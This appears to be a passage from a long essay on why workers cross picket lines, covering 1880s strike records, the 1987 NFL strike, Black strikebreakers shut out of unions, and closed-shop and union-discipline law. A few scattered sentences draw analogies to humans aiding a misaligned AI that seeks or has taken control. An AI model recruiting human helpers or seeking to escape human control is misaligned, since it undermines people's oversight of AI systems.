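That estimate may be too high. Isaac and colleagues mention that the Knights were known for giving money to strikers who had no union, and a town full of Knights probably had fewer people willing to take a striker's job. So a branch could have helped strikes that no union had backed. Still, if Bittarello is even half right, the simple comparison understated the effect of unions. Isaac and colleagues had nothing like the Knights' branches to help them correct their estimate of the effect of replacement workers.

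The bureau's method of counting replacements is, if anything, a bigger problem. According to Bittarello, the agents recorded the number of new employees after a strike and left out temporary strikebreakers. In April 1881, for example, railroad freight handlers in Chicago struck for higher pay, and the companies hired strikebreakers, who were inexperienced and faced intimidation. The companies gave in after five days of negotiations. If the companies then let the strikebreakers go, the tables would show a successful strike with no replacements.

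Strikes that workers won in spite of strikebreakers may therefore be missing from the 40 percent, which would make replacements seem more harmful to strikes than they were. The records also miss temporary strikebreakers in strikes that workers lost, which would have the opposite effect. That omission was probably less common, because an employer that had won was freer to keep its new employees than one that had just agreed to take the strikers back. Some of the new employees may not have been strikebreakers, since a long, losing strike would have driven some workers to find jobs elsewhere and left their places empty.

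The adjustments may distort the result. Geraghty and Wiseman criticised an earlier study of these records because it adjusted for the length of a strike, which is itself an outcome of the contest. Isaac and colleagues made the same adjustment and also adjusted for the employer's losses. Replacements hurt strikers largely by reducing those losses, so the second adjustment hides part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

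Isaac and colleagues write that nobody had previously studied how replacements affected the outcome of strikes, but Rosenbloom's working paper had already reported a large negative effect after accounting for other features of the strikes. His result supports their calculations, but it can't show whether replacements caused strikes to fail, because it comes from the same tables and has the same gaps.

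Replacements very likely harmed strikers, since employers would hardly have paid a high price for them if they had been useless. But the 33 points are best read as the difference between strikes that ended with new people in the strikers' jobs and strikes that did not. The effect of sending for replacements may have been much smaller.

The records also leave out disputes that never became strikes. Biggs gives the example of the foundry workers at the McCormick Harvesting Machine Company in Chicago, who threatened to strike in April 1881 and got their raise before the deadline. Other workers must have stayed at their jobs because they knew how easily the employer could replace them. Biggs takes the success rate of 62 percent as a sign that workers generally struck when they thought the odds were in their favour. If so, the workers with most to fear from replacements appear least often in the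 tables, and a study of strikes can't measure what they lost because of that fear.

### Policing in New York and Chicago

Replacements did less damage in some places than in others. Isaac and colleagues thought the police might explain part of the difference. They could not trace police policy in all 670 towns and cities in their data, so they compared the two with the most strikes.

In New York, every mayor elected between 1872 and 1886 was a prominent merchant or manufacturer. During a strike at the Steinway piano factory in 1872, the police clubbed strikers and escorted strikebreakers through the picket line, and they handled later strikes there in much the same way. Policemen sometimes did the strikers' work themselves. Chicago's mayor, Carter Harrison, depended on working-class voters. He controlled police appointments and promotions, and chose commanders who sympathised with labour.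 When brickmakers, ore shovelers and blast-furnace workers struck in the Bridgeport district in 1882, the police let strikers and their neighbours confront the strikebreakers, and all three groups of workers won their strikes.

Employers used replacements in 39 percent of strikes in New York and 40 percent in Chicago. Replacements reduced the chance of success by about 35 percentage points in New York and 21 in Chicago. This 14-point difference is as large as the estimated benefit of having a union.

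This comparison suggests that replacements were much more effective when the government protected them, but the two cities also had different industries and supplies of labour. A better test would follow one city as its policy changed. Chicago's police became harsher from 1885, and especially after the Haymarket bombing of May 1886, but the records that Isaac and colleagues used stop at the end of 1886.

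The equal use of replacements in Chicago and New York is also odd. If Chicago's crowds regularly drove strikebreakers away before a strike ended, the agents should have found fewer new employees there. Either Chicago's employers tried replacements more often, or the crowds usually failed to drive strikebreakers away and weakened the employers in some other way, perhaps by making it hard to get much work done.

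### What whole strikes can't show about individual workers

The tables are good evidence of which strikes succeeded and what those strikes had in common, but they provide very little evidence of why any one person worked during a strike. Isaac and colleagues treat anything short of a full turnout as a sign of strikebreaking inside the workplace. But if the moulders in a foundry struck and the carpenters did not, the carpenters may have thought the strike didn't concern them, and perhaps nobody had asked them to join. Others who kept working may have needed the money, disapproved of the strike, or feared for their jobs.

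Bittarello reanalyzed an earlier study and found that strikes in larger workplaces were less likely to succeed. He estimated that doubling the workforce lowered the chance of success by about two percentage points for strikes with roughly even odds. This fits Olson's argument about large groups. But larger employers probably also had more money and could hold out longer, in which case their workers might have been just as loyal as anyone else's. This makes it hard to choose between the models.

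The agents also didn't record when each striker went back to work. Ninety people who returned separately because they had run out of money would look the same as ninety who returned because others had, so the tables can't be used to test Granovetter's account of how a return spreads. The bureau left out the names of the firms, so nobody can follow the same workers from one strike to the next to test the implication of Naylor's model that a successful strike can strengthen a workplace for years.

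Even less is known about the replacements. The bureau did not record race or ethnicity, although those brought in from elsewhere were often unemployed immigrants or Black Americans. *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal* (Whatley, 1993) quotes John Mitchell, the president of the mineworkers' union, who complained in 1901 that employers were importing Black workers to replace both white miners and Black union men. Discrimination left some of these recruits with few other ways to get a job.

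Some recruits didn't know they were being hired to replace strikers. In 1881 the owners of a foundry in Newark brought in 50 men from New York, who learned of the strike when they arrived. They refused to start work and demanded a day's pay for the journey. The agents counted only men who were still employed when the strike ended, so the tables would omit these 50 but could include recruits who had agreed to work.

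## Player records, surveys and histories of who crossed picket lines

The records of the 1880s don't show when each striker went back to work or what he stood to gain by it. There is much better evidence from the strike that players in the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, began in September 1987. The league carried on without them, and newspapers reported who returned, often with the reasons the players gave.

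### The 1987 football strike

The players' main demand was free agency, the right to join any team once a contract had expired. In theory they already had it, but a player's old team could match any offer or take compensation for losing him, which discouraged other teams from bidding. If the strike succeeded, players who had crossed the picket line would gain the same rights as those who had stayed out.

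The players had also struck for 57 days in 1982, when the clubs did not hire replacements and, according to a league official, lost $200 million. The clubs prepared for the 1987 strike by telling players they released before the season that a strike might give them a second chance, according to *A Divisive Time, The 1987 Strike Caused Frustration For Cowboys Veterans*, a history on the Dallas Cowboys' website. When the strike began, the clubs cancelled one weekend of games while they signed these men and others from a recently folded league. They then resumed the season, and the results counted.

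The replacements played poor football, but they only had to be good enough to keep the league on television. When Dallas played the New York Jets, 12,370 people attended and the officials called 26 penalties. Back in Dallas, two of every three television sets in use were showing the game.

Clubs paid each player's salary in 16 instalments, one per game. *The Irreplaceable Players of the 1987 Strike*, an account by the players' union (NFLPA), reports that strikers lost an average of $15,000 a game and that the union had no strike fund. From October 5, a striker who wanted to play and be paid that weekend had to report by 1 p.m. on Wednesday, so strikers faced the same choice every week.

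Early in the strike, 86 players went back. Later, 37 more returned in a single day, bringing the total to 129. The union's figures imply that about 240 of the league's 1,585 players had crossed by the end. These counts may not all use the same definition, but they suggest that the return was speeding up. Strikes fail this way in the threshold and custom models, but we would also expect this pattern if players were separately running out of money or giving up hope.

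The union called off the strike on Thursday, October 15, with none of its demands met. Because the players had missed Wednesday's deadline for returning, the clubs kept them out of that weekend's games and didn't pay them. In *National Football League* (1992), the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, found this unlawful. It noted that the league imposed no such deadline on players who stayed away to get a better contract for themselves.

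Nearly 85 percent of the players were still on strike when the union gave in. Players who crossed the picket line made the replacement games more attractive, but the league could have staged the games without them. No Washington player crossed, and the team's replacements won all three of their games, the last against a Dallas team that included several stars who had crossed.

### Which players crossed

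*Difficult Choices* (Gramm and Schnell, 1994) used duration analysis to study the players' decisions. This method estimates the chance that a player still on strike will cross in the next period, and how that chance varies with his circumstances. If 10 of 100 strikers cross in the first week and 18 of the remaining 90 cross in the second, the chance of crossing has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The method can also account for things that change during the strike, such as how many teammates have already crossed.

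Researchers found that whether a player crossed the picket line depended on whether his teammates did, how long he could expect his career to last, how much he needed the income, and how much he stood to gain from the union's demands. Nonwhite players were less willing to cross if their team's union representative was also nonwhite.

The result on income fits Olson's theory, but the results on teammates and the union's demands do not, because under his theory neither should make much difference to a player's choice. The union's demands shouldn't matter in Calvete and Griebeler's main model either. Perhaps players who expected to gain a lot from free agency felt they should share the burden of winning it, a motive that neither theory includes.

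A player near the end of his career had little time left to benefit from free agency, and each missed game cost him a larger share of his remaining earnings. The Dallas running back Tony Dorsett, who was 33, said he had almost nothing to gain from the strike. His teammate Doug Cosbie was in much the same position, but he felt he had no choice but to stay on strike because he was the team's union representative.

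The result on race has several possible explanations. Nonwhite players may have cared more about a nonwhite representative's opinion of them, as in Naylor's model, or felt more strongly that the union was theirs. The representative may also have talked to them more often.

### Why some teams crossed together

Players who crossed the picket line were heavily concentrated on certain teams. The Dallas Cowboys history gives totals for the four teams that had the most. Quirky Research (2017), a blog, names the players who were on a roster in the first two weeks of the season and then joined their team for a replacement game.

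| Team | Crossovers (Dallas Cowboys) | Crossovers (Quirky Research) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Raiders | 26 | 13 |
| Los Angeles Rams | 24 | 11 |
| St. Louis Cardinals | 22 | 17 |
| Dallas Cowboys | 21 | 7 |
| Washington | 0 | 0 |

The larger numbers probably include injured players. Several in Dallas crossed on the first day to get medical treatment, and the league had told clubs not to pay injured men who picketed or stayed away. The injured players who crossed didn't do any striker's work, so the shorter list is a better measure of strikebreaking. It has no crossovers from Chicago, Minnesota, Philadelphia or Washington, but according to the Dallas history, only Washington had none.

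The shorter list has about 150 names, and 68 of them come from five teams. If the same number of crossovers had been spread at random among 28 teams of 45 players, a given team would have had about a one in 300 chance of having none. Four teams had none, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Some players followed or consulted their teammates. Twelve of the 37 players who crossed on one day played for San Francisco, including star quarterback Joe Montana. The Los Angeles Times' *Five More Ram Players Cross the Picket Line* reported that four of the five had spoken with teammates first. One of them, Greg Meisner, worried about how crossing would affect his friendships with the players still on strike.

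Teammates also had the same employer, and employers behaved very differently. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, contrasts Washington, where the coach urged the strikers to stay together, with Dallas, where the club tried to divide them. The Dallas president, Tex Schramm, had put clauses in veterans' contracts that let the club withhold deferred pay if a player missed work. During the strike the club sent Dorsett and three other strikers letters invoking such clauses, and three of the four then crossed.

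Dorsett risked losing almost half of a $6.4 million annuity if he stayed on strike. About a week earlier, he had called his teammate Randy White "Captain Scab" for crossing. He said he had been willing to give up his salary but not his long-term security, and after work he rejoined the pickets. He seems to have stayed loyal to the union and crossed because staying out had become much more expensive.

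Threats like these make the effect of teammates in Gramm and Schnell's results hard to interpret. If a club frightens ten players into crossing, each will have nine teammates who crossed, even if none of them influenced another. Local support for unions may also have mattered. More than 4,000 union members demonstrated outside the stadium in Philadelphia, where no player on the shorter list crossed, but 16 crossed in Pittsburgh, a famous union town.

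The players' union gave up its status as their bargaining representative in 1989, players sued the league, and they got free agency in 1993. A former union lawyer said the strike had helped by showing how strongly the players wanted it, though he had an obvious reason to see it that way. The outcome shows that a group too divided to win a strike can still win in court, as long as the stronger side has to obey the court.

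### What workers say they would do

One survey asked unionised employees whether they would cross the picket line if their union called a strike over pay and conditions. Those who said they might cross had different views of union representation, striking and picketing from those who said they would not. Those who might cross also earned less per hour, were willing to strike for fewer weeks, and were more willing to look for other work during a strike.

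The difference in wages suggests that people with little money to fall back on find it hardest to stay out. If only lost pay mattered, low-paid workers would find it easier, because they lose fewer dollars for each week on strike. The deciding factor is probably how long a household can manage without the wage. The willingness to find other work also matters, because a striker who earns money elsewhere can hold out longer without helping the employer. Some of the potential crossovers may have needed an income more than they objected to the strike.

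People asked whether they would cross a picket line lose no pay and face no pickets when they answer. Some may be ashamed to admit that they would cross, and others may say they would but then find they can't walk past their friends. Kevin Sweeney, a quarterback whom Dallas had released before the 1987 season, came from a union family, and his grandfathers had been miners. He told a reporter that he would absolutely not play during the strike. After a day or so, his father persuaded him that this was his best chance of an NFL career, and he signed for a $1,000 bonus. Dorsett also crossed the picket line, about a week after he had condemned doing so.

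Research on a real strike gives somewhat more reason to trust what people say. During a 29-day strike by university faculty, union members' votes on whether to strike and whether to accept the contract predicted whether they crossed the picket line. Crossing was also related to members' commitment to the union, support from colleagues, satisfaction with the administration and what they thought they would lose by striking. Some of these attitudes may have resulted from the decision, since people who have crossed have a motive to think less of the union. That is less likely to explain the link with votes, at least those cast before the strike began.

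Surveys can probably identify the groups most likely to cross a picket line, but they are less reliable at predicting how many people will cross, because the employer can change the terms during the strike. A poll on whether people would help a misaligned AI would be even less reliable, since respondents would have to imagine the AI, the offer and everyone else's behavior.

Laboratory experiments could answer some questions that records and surveys leave open, but researchers do not seem to have run any on crossing a picket line. An experimenter could pay people to work, let them strike together for a higher rate, and then tell some of them that others had gone back to work. If those people crossed more often than people who had heard nothing, shared pressure from a club could not explain the difference. The same experiment could vary whether crossovers paid a penalty immediately or only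 if the strike succeeded, since that timing is so important in Calvete and Griebeler's model. A small experiment would still leave out the years of friendship that Meisner was worried about.

### Professional strikebreaking agencies

Replacement workers had no such friendships to lose, and in the early twentieth century employers could hire them in large numbers from specialist firms. Pearl Bergoff, a former private detective in New York, founded one of these firms with his brother in 1907. He supplied replacement workers and armed guards, and boasted of having as many as 10,000 strikebreakers on his payroll. One railroad reportedly paid him $2 million in 1920.

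Bergoff often mistreated his own recruits. In 1909, some 8,000 workers of 16 nationalities struck at the Pressed Steel Car Company in McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania. Bergoff's agency sent in immigrants who did not know about the strike. Some arrived in boxcars after two days without food, and guards kept them inside the plant, robbed them and threatened them. About 200 of them eventually quit, formed their own union and camped by the Ohio River to demand their back wages. The company gave in to the original strikers in September, after 22 people had died.

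Agencies made it much easier for employers to find people with no ties to the strikers, but McKees Rocks shows that such people could be unreliable. They had come for the wages, and many had no reason to stay once the agency failed to pay them. A strikebreaker who joined the stronger side expecting to profit could also find that he had no way to make it keep its promises.

Other recruits refused before they had done any work. The 50 men from New York who turned back at the Newark foundry in 1881 owed the strikers nothing, and no union could have expelled them for working. They may have sympathised with the strikers, feared them, or resented the owners for not telling them about the strike. Whatever their reason, learning about the strike was enough to stop them, without fines or violence. This gives some support to the Fall River organisers' practice of sending notices to other mill towns.

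In the late 1890s, coal companies in Illinois and Kansas advertised in other states for Black miners, offering high wages, steady work and travel money. They didn't mention that their own miners were on strike, evidently because they expected the truth to put people off. In 1899 the Illinois legislature made it an offence to bring in workers by false advertising. The economist Warren Whatley notes in *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal* that some Black recruits who had been deceived refused to work, as the men in Newark had. But he considers such deception the exception, and holds that most Black strikebreakers knew what they were doing, had experience in industry and had their own reasons.

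### Workers whom the unions kept out

Whatley searched the historical literature and found 141 strikes between 1847 and 1929 that employers had broken with Black workers. His list is certainly incomplete, but employers used replacements in about 40 percent of strikes in the early 1880s alone, so Black workers must have broken only a small share of the total. Earlier historians thought white strikers noticed and resented Black strikebreakers far more than the white ones beside them.

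Many of the unions involved did not admit Black members. Several railroad unions excluded them in their constitutions. In Chicago, the building unions shut out Black craftsmen from the South, who had to work as domestic servants until a strike in 1900 gave them a chance to return to their trades. When the American Railway Union struck against the Pullman company in 1894, its constitution was widely known to bar Black workers. Some of those who broke the strike formed what they called the Anti-Railway Union.

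The reasoning behind a strike doesn't apply to a worker whom the union keeps out of the trade. In the earlier example, victory was worth $6,000 to each of the 100 workers, including any who crossed, but it is worth nothing to him and may even harm him by making the union stronger. If he crosses, he isn't free riding, because he won't share in the gain, and he is hardly a defector, because the union had already turned him away. People who expected nothing from a future under human control might see an offer from an AI in much the same way.

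Exclusion also made the word "scab" less hurtful to Black strikebreakers. In white working-class neighbourhoods, strikebreakers could become outcasts. But a Black strikebreaker usually lived among people who often considered strikebreaking legitimate, especially against a union that discriminated. In Naylor's terms, he cared about his reputation as much as anyone, but he didn't need the strikers' respect.

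Strikebreakers and their supporters gave practical reasons for crossing picket lines. The *Chicago Defender*, the city's leading Black newspaper, advised its readers to join unions that would treat them as equals, but defended strikebreaking as a way into industries that had shut them out. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) told the American Federation of Labor in 1924 that the Black worker was entering skilled work "mainly and necessarily as a 'scab.'" Strikebreaking could bring large gains, including better jobs and higher pay. During the 1919 steel strike, companies recruiting in Chicago hired 8,000 Black workers and turned away another 500.

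Black communities did not all take this view. In the 1920s, the Pittsburgh branch of the Urban League, a Black civic organisation, refused to send job applicants to coal mines that were on strike, although many Black workers in the city broke strikes anyway. In 1922, Milwaukee's main Black organisations jointly opposed a rumoured plan to bring in Black strikebreakers, as the city's Black population was small and feared reprisals. Black workers also went on strike themselves, and employers in Alabama's coalfields used immigrants to break those strikes.

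European immigrants also took strikers' jobs, often because they were unemployed and knew nobody in town, so exclusion was not the only cause of strikebreaking. Whatley found that employers used Black strikebreakers less often in years when more immigrants arrived, which suggests they treated the two groups as substitutes. The effect looks small. Whatley gives the unit of immigration as 10,000 people, but it was probably 100,000, because in a companion calculation the smaller unit would mean that more than 100 percent of strikes failed in some years. If so, a year with a million immigrants would have had about one fewer incident of Black strikebreaking than a year with 300,000, against an average of about two a year.

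Low pay in the South also mattered. *The AFL Campaign to Organize Steel Workers, 1918–1919* (2016) attributes the campaign's racial conflict to split labour markets, in which employers can pay one group of workers less than another for the same work. But union discrimination helped create that split by leaving Black workers with few better offers.

The best evidence that exclusion mattered comes from unions that ended it. The Sons of Vulcan, an ironworkers' union that barred Black members, lost a strike in Pittsburgh in 1875 when employers brought in experienced Black ironworkers from Richmond, Virginia. Reorganised under a new name, the union voted in 1881 to admit Black workers and set out to recruit the Richmond men so that employers could not use them again. The Knights of Labor enrolled the Black strikebreakers whom the railroad owner Jay Gould used against them in 1886.

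A much larger change came in the 1930s, when the new Congress of Industrial Organizations set out to organise Black and white workers together. Arnesen (2021), in *Civil Rights and the Labor Movement*, describes Black Americans turning decisively in favour of unions, and some 400,000 Black workers had joined by 1943. The Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a Black railroad union, had made this shift easier by spending years winning over ministers, women's clubs and the NAACP. Whatley gives more credit to the labour law of 1935 and the political debate over wages, which pushed Black organisations to make peace with the unions. Because these changes came so close together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

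The timing in Pittsburgh and Chicago also suggests that strikebreaking helped Black workers get into unions. The ironworkers and the Chicago building unions admitted Black workers only after they had broken the unions' strikes. Black organisations learned from this, and by the 1920s they were openly threatening to break strikes unless unions admitted Black workers.

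## Changes in the law on compulsory membership and union discipline

Unions that refused to admit Black workers harmed them most in trades where nobody could get a job without a union card. Control over hiring also gave unions considerable power over their own members during a strike. American and British governments removed that control in stages, and the results give some idea of how much unions had depended on it.

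### How a closed shop deters crossing

Closed shop agreements set conditions for keeping a job as well as getting one. Justice Lewis Powell explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pattern Makers v. NLRB* (1985) that workers in a closed shop had to attend union meetings, support the union's leaders and obey its rules to keep their jobs.

A worker who crosses the picket line breaks the union's rules. When the strike is over, the union can put him on trial and expel him. Under a closed-shop agreement, the employer then has to dismiss him because he is no longer a member. If other employers in the trade have signed the same agreement, they can't hire him either.

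In the earlier example of 100 workers, each was $1,970 better off crossing. If expulsion would push a worker into a job that paid $2,000 a year less for five years, he would lose $10,000. Crossing is a bad bargain for him if he thinks there is more than about a one in five chance that the union will be able to carry out its threat.

That chance depends on whether the union survives the strike. An employer that has beaten the union will probably end the agreement and keep the workers who helped it, so the threat is weakest when the strike is going badly, as in Calvete and Griebeler's model. But a union with agreements across a whole trade can lose at one firm and still keep the crossover out of jobs at the others.

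The employer carries out this punishment. It might agree to do so in return for skilled labour or a workplace without disputes, as long as it expects to keep dealing with the union. An AI that had taken control would have no such reason to shun the people who had helped it.

### Union shops and agency fees

A union has less power in a union shop than in a closed shop because it doesn't control hiring. Workers who have not joined the union pay it an agency fee, which covers their share of the cost of bargaining but not of the union's political work. The table shows what each arrangement has meant under American law.

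| Arrangement | What a worker must do to keep the job | What the union can take from a worker who crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed shop (banned in 1947) | Belong to the union and obey its rules | His job, and perhaps other jobs in the trade |
| Union shop (since 1947) | Pay dues | His membership, and sometimes a fine |
| Agency fee | Pay a share of bargaining costs | Nothing, if he never joined |

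A union shop gave a union little power over members who crossed a picket line. William Kohl, a patternmaker in Beloit, Wisconsin, went back to work during a strike in 1977, and his union expelled him and told his employer to discharge him under the union shop agreement. Two weeks later the union offered to readmit him if he paid his back dues, a fee and $4,200 in damages for deserting the strike. Kohl refused to pay and kept his job.

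Union shops and agency fees therefore stop workers from avoiding payment, but not from crossing a picket line. These arrangements may still help strikers indirectly, since a union with more income can afford a larger strike fund.

### American law since 1935

Congress legalised closed shop agreements in 1935, and they were common by the early 1940s, but the Taft-Hartley Act banned them in 1947. Under section 8(a)(3), an employer can still agree to make its employees pay dues after their first thirty days, but it can't discharge someone the union has expelled unless the expulsion was for not paying dues. Senator Robert Taft assured opponents that unions could still "fire any members they wish to fire," but they couldn't make the employer discharge those people. The Act also let states ban compulsory dues, and about half now do, through what supporters call right-to-work laws.

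Unions could still fine their members, but it was unclear whether they could sue to collect. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the question in *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1967). The United Automobile Workers had struck at two Allis-Chalmers plants in Wisconsin in 1959 and again in 1962. At least two thirds of each local branch had voted for the strikes by secret ballot, but some members crossed the picket lines. The branches tried them for "conduct unbecoming a Union member," fined them between $20 and $100, and sued one of them, Benjamin Natzke, as a test case.

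The Court ruled for the union, five to four. The majority thought unions needed fines because expulsion was a poor substitute. Expulsion from a strong union can hurt a worker far more than a reasonable fine. A weak union loses strength whenever it expels someone, so it may have to overlook disobedience. The majority also quoted the legal scholar Clyde Summers's warning that expelled members might undercut union wages or later act as strikebreakers.

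The fines in this case probably kept very few people from crossing picket lines. The largest was roughly a week's pay for an American factory worker at the time, while several of the strikes lasted months. In three of the four strikes, the union apparently didn't mention fines until the strike was over. In the fourth, one local warned members already at work that each day might count as a separate offence, with a $100 fine. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, pointed out that a worker "would have to be well paid indeed" to take that risk.

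Members could also avoid fines by resigning from the union. In *Scofield v. NLRB* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed unions to enforce reasonable rules on members who were free to leave the union and could keep their jobs by paying dues. Three years later, the Court held that a union could not fine 31 workers who had resigned before they crossed the picket line.

The Pattern Makers' League, Kohl's union, tried to stop this. In 1976 it amended its constitution to forbid resignations during a strike or when one seemed imminent. On May 5, 1977, 43 of its members in Rockford, Illinois, and Beloit went on strike. In early September, after the two locals had rejected a contract offer, Kohl resigned and returned to work the next day. Ten more members resigned and went back over the following three months. The union refused to accept their resignations and fined each of them about as much as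 he had earned during the strike.

In the worked example, a fine of this kind would take all of the $2,000 that a worker saved by crossing the picket line, just enough to make crossing unprofitable. Yet about a quarter of the patternmakers crossed. They may have doubted that the union could collect, because the National Labor Relations Board had been ruling against such fines since 1972.

In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the Board's position, again by five to four, as a reasonable reading of the law. By then the Board had decided that any restriction on resigning was unlawful, and an appeals court later accepted this broader rule, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. An American union can still fine a member who crosses a picket line without resigning, but members can avoid the fine by sending in a resignation letter first.

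Powell did not expect this to do strikes much harm. He argued that members would be reluctant to resign because they would lose their vote on the union's officers and dues. That loss seems minor for a family that has gone months without a wage. Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, feared that one worker's return would have a "snowballing effect," and thought this had apparently happened among the patternmakers. The dates are consistent with his view, but also with eleven men separately running out of money or patience.

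Mark Janus, an employee of the state of Illinois, objected to paying an agency fee to a union he had not joined. In *Janus v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2018), a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that such fees violated public employees' freedom of speech, and overruled a 1977 decision that had allowed them. The ruling did not cover private employers or change the law on fining union members who cross picket lines.

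### British law from the 1970s to 1990

The closed shop peaked in Britain in the late 1970s. Under laws that a Labour government passed in 1974 and 1976, an employer with a closed shop agreement could fairly dismiss a worker who refused to join the union, unless the worker objected on religious grounds. In 1976, British Rail dismissed three men for refusing to join. In *Young, James and Webster v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated the men's freedom of association, though it did not condemn closed shops in general.

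Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government had already begun to restrict the closed shop, and it went on to remove all legal support for it.

| Employment Act | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1980 | A new closed shop needed the votes of 80 percent of the workers it would cover, and people with deeply held personal objections could refuse to join |
| 1982 | Existing closed shops also needed approval in a ballot, by 80 percent of those covered or 85 percent of those voting |
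| 1988 | Dismissing anyone for not belonging to a union became unfair in every case |
| 1990 | Employers could no longer refuse to hire people because they were not union members |

Section 3 of the Act of 1988 also gave union members a right not to suffer "unjustifiable" discipline, which included discipline for refusing to join or support a strike. A union could not fine or expel a member for this, or take away his benefits, even if a large majority had voted for the strike in a lawful ballot. Opponents called this a "scab's charter." Parliament later moved the rule into sections 64 and 65 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992.

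British law thus gave members who crossed picket lines more protection than American law did. An American had to resign from the union to escape a fine, but a British worker could remain a member even if he voted for a strike and crossed the picket line the next day.

### What happened when compulsion ended

American states adopted right-to-work laws at different times, so economists can compare states that changed their laws with states that did not. In *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting* (2022), Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd studied five states that had adopted such laws since 2011. They tracked union membership and wages before and after each change. They also compared industries where unions were strong with industries where the law could have little effect.

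Five years after a state adopted the law, the share of workers in unions was about 4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and wages were about 1 percent lower. Nearly all of the effect came from construction, education and public administration, where unionisation fell by almost 13 points and wages by more than 4 percent. Wisconsin, one of the five states, had stripped most of its public employees of bargaining rights in 2011, which may explain some of that fall.

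In an earlier study, *What Do Right-to-Work Laws Do?* (2016), Eren and Ozbeklik found fewer effects. They examined Oklahoma, which adopted its law in 2001. They combined data from other states into a "synthetic" Oklahoma that had followed a similar path before 2001, and used it to estimate what would have happened without the law. Private-sector unionisation fell, but they found no effect on average private-sector wages or on total employment.

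Together these results suggest that compulsory dues help sustain unions, but that Olson overstated the need for compulsion when he called some form of it indispensable to most unions' survival. In right-to-work states, most workers covered by a union contract still pay dues they could legally avoid.

*Janus* was a harder test because it ended agency fees for public employees nationwide at once. In a dissent quoted by the libertarian Cato Institute, Justice Elena Kagan predicted that as some people stopped paying, the rest would have to pay more, would "begin to feel like suckers," and would leave too. Booth's model has a similar mechanism, in which shrinking membership spreads a union's fixed costs over fewer people and reduces the reputation that members gain from belonging.

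No such collapse had happened by 2024. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 33.9 percent of public employees belonged to unions in 2018 and 32.2 percent in 2024. Some places had larger losses than the national figure shows, and that figure includes states that had never allowed the fees. Unions had also expected the ruling and worked hard to sign people up. Still, most members had a reason to stay other than legal compulsion, such as loyalty, habit or the regard of their colleagues.

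In Britain, union membership fell from about 13 million in 1979 to just under 10 million in 1990. Over the same period, annual working days lost to strikes fell from 29.5 million to 1.9 million, according to official figures. Other factors besides the end of the closed shop contributed to these declines. Unemployment passed three million in the early 1980s, and many of the factories and mines where unions were strongest closed. New laws required ballots before strikes and restricted sympathy strikes. Most of the fall in membership came before 1988, although the earlier Acts had weakened the closed shop by then.

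The miners' strike of 1984–85 also shows that a closed shop had little power against a determined employer. Coal mining was largely a closed shop when the strike began, but most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The National Coal Board wanted them at work, so it was very unlikely to dismiss them at the union's request.

Strikes also remained possible after legal discipline ended. British workers lost about 2.5 million days to strikes in 2022, the most since 1989, although their unions had no power to punish anyone who crossed a picket line. Many of those strikes lasted a day or two at a time, so each worker had less to gain by crossing than in a long strike.

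None of these figures measures how often workers cross picket lines. Whether a worker pays dues does not determine whether they will cross. Wages are an even less direct measure, because they depend on everything else that affects a union's bargaining power. Days lost to strikes depend on how many strikes unions call and how long they last, and a union that expects its members to cross may not call one.

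A proper test would compare how many workers crossed in similar strikes before and after *Pattern Makers* or the British Act of 1988. The football strike of 1987 offers some evidence. Two years after *Pattern Makers*, any player could have avoided a union fine by resigning, yet the great majority were still out when the union gave in. Something other than the fear of a fine must have kept most of them out for more than three weeks, though the strike doesn't show how many would have crossed if the union had been able to fine them.

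### The dispute over compulsory membership

Supporters of compulsory fees say that everyone who benefits from a union's work should help pay for it. American unions must by law bargain for non-members too, and may not discriminate against them (Emory Law, 2018). On this view, a worker who takes the wage the union negotiated and pays nothing is living off his colleagues, and the law prevents them from stopping him.

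Janus replied that he had never wanted what the union offered. In the majority opinion, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Janus saw himself as "more like a person shanghaied for an unwanted voyage" than a free rider on a bus. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules mandatory union dues violate free speech rights of public employees* reports that Alito held that avoiding free riders was not a strong enough reason for the fee, whichever description fitted most non-members.

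The economist Moorhouse (1982), in *Compulsory Unionism and the Free-Rider Doctrine*, objected to an earlier step in the argument. He pointed out that unions must represent everyone only because the labour law of 1935 requires it. Without that rule, a union could bargain only for its members, leave other workers to make their own contracts, and charge a fee for handling a grievance, as it can for insurance. He also denied that everyone shares in a union's gains, since some workers may lose their jobs when wages rise, and seniority rules help older workers but harm younger ones.

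His solution would work better for grievances than for wages. An employer that paid union members more than their colleagues would give everyone a reason to join, so it would often prefer to give everyone the same raise. Nonmembers would then benefit without paying dues, even if no law required it. Moorhouse is right that some workers lose by a union's success and so aren't free riders, but many others gain and would rather not pay.

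The other main objection to compulsion is that people should be free not to associate, and that unions abuse power over those who can't leave. Senator Taft thought many workers had more choice of employer than of union leader. Moorhouse argued that union officials could raise compulsory dues and spend the money on better offices and expense accounts. He also said they used their control over grievances to discipline members who had fallen out of favour.

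Black workers had experienced much worse. In 1944 the Supreme Court heard the case of Bester Steele, a Black locomotive fireman. The union that represented him did not admit Black workers and had negotiated an agreement that pushed them out of the better jobs. A union's duty to represent everyone fairly comes from that case. If the union had run a closed shop, it would have kept Steele out of the trade altogether.

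Defenders of union discipline answer that members can govern their unions as citizens govern a country. In *Allis-Chalmers*, Justice William Brennan compared a union fine to a penalty for not paying income tax. He pointed out that Congress had passed a law in 1959 to guarantee members free speech, equal votes and fair trials within their unions. Two of the workers who crossed the picket line had attended the meetings at which their union voted to strike. Justice Black replied that a worker who had joined only because of a union shop agreement had not freely consented to anything.

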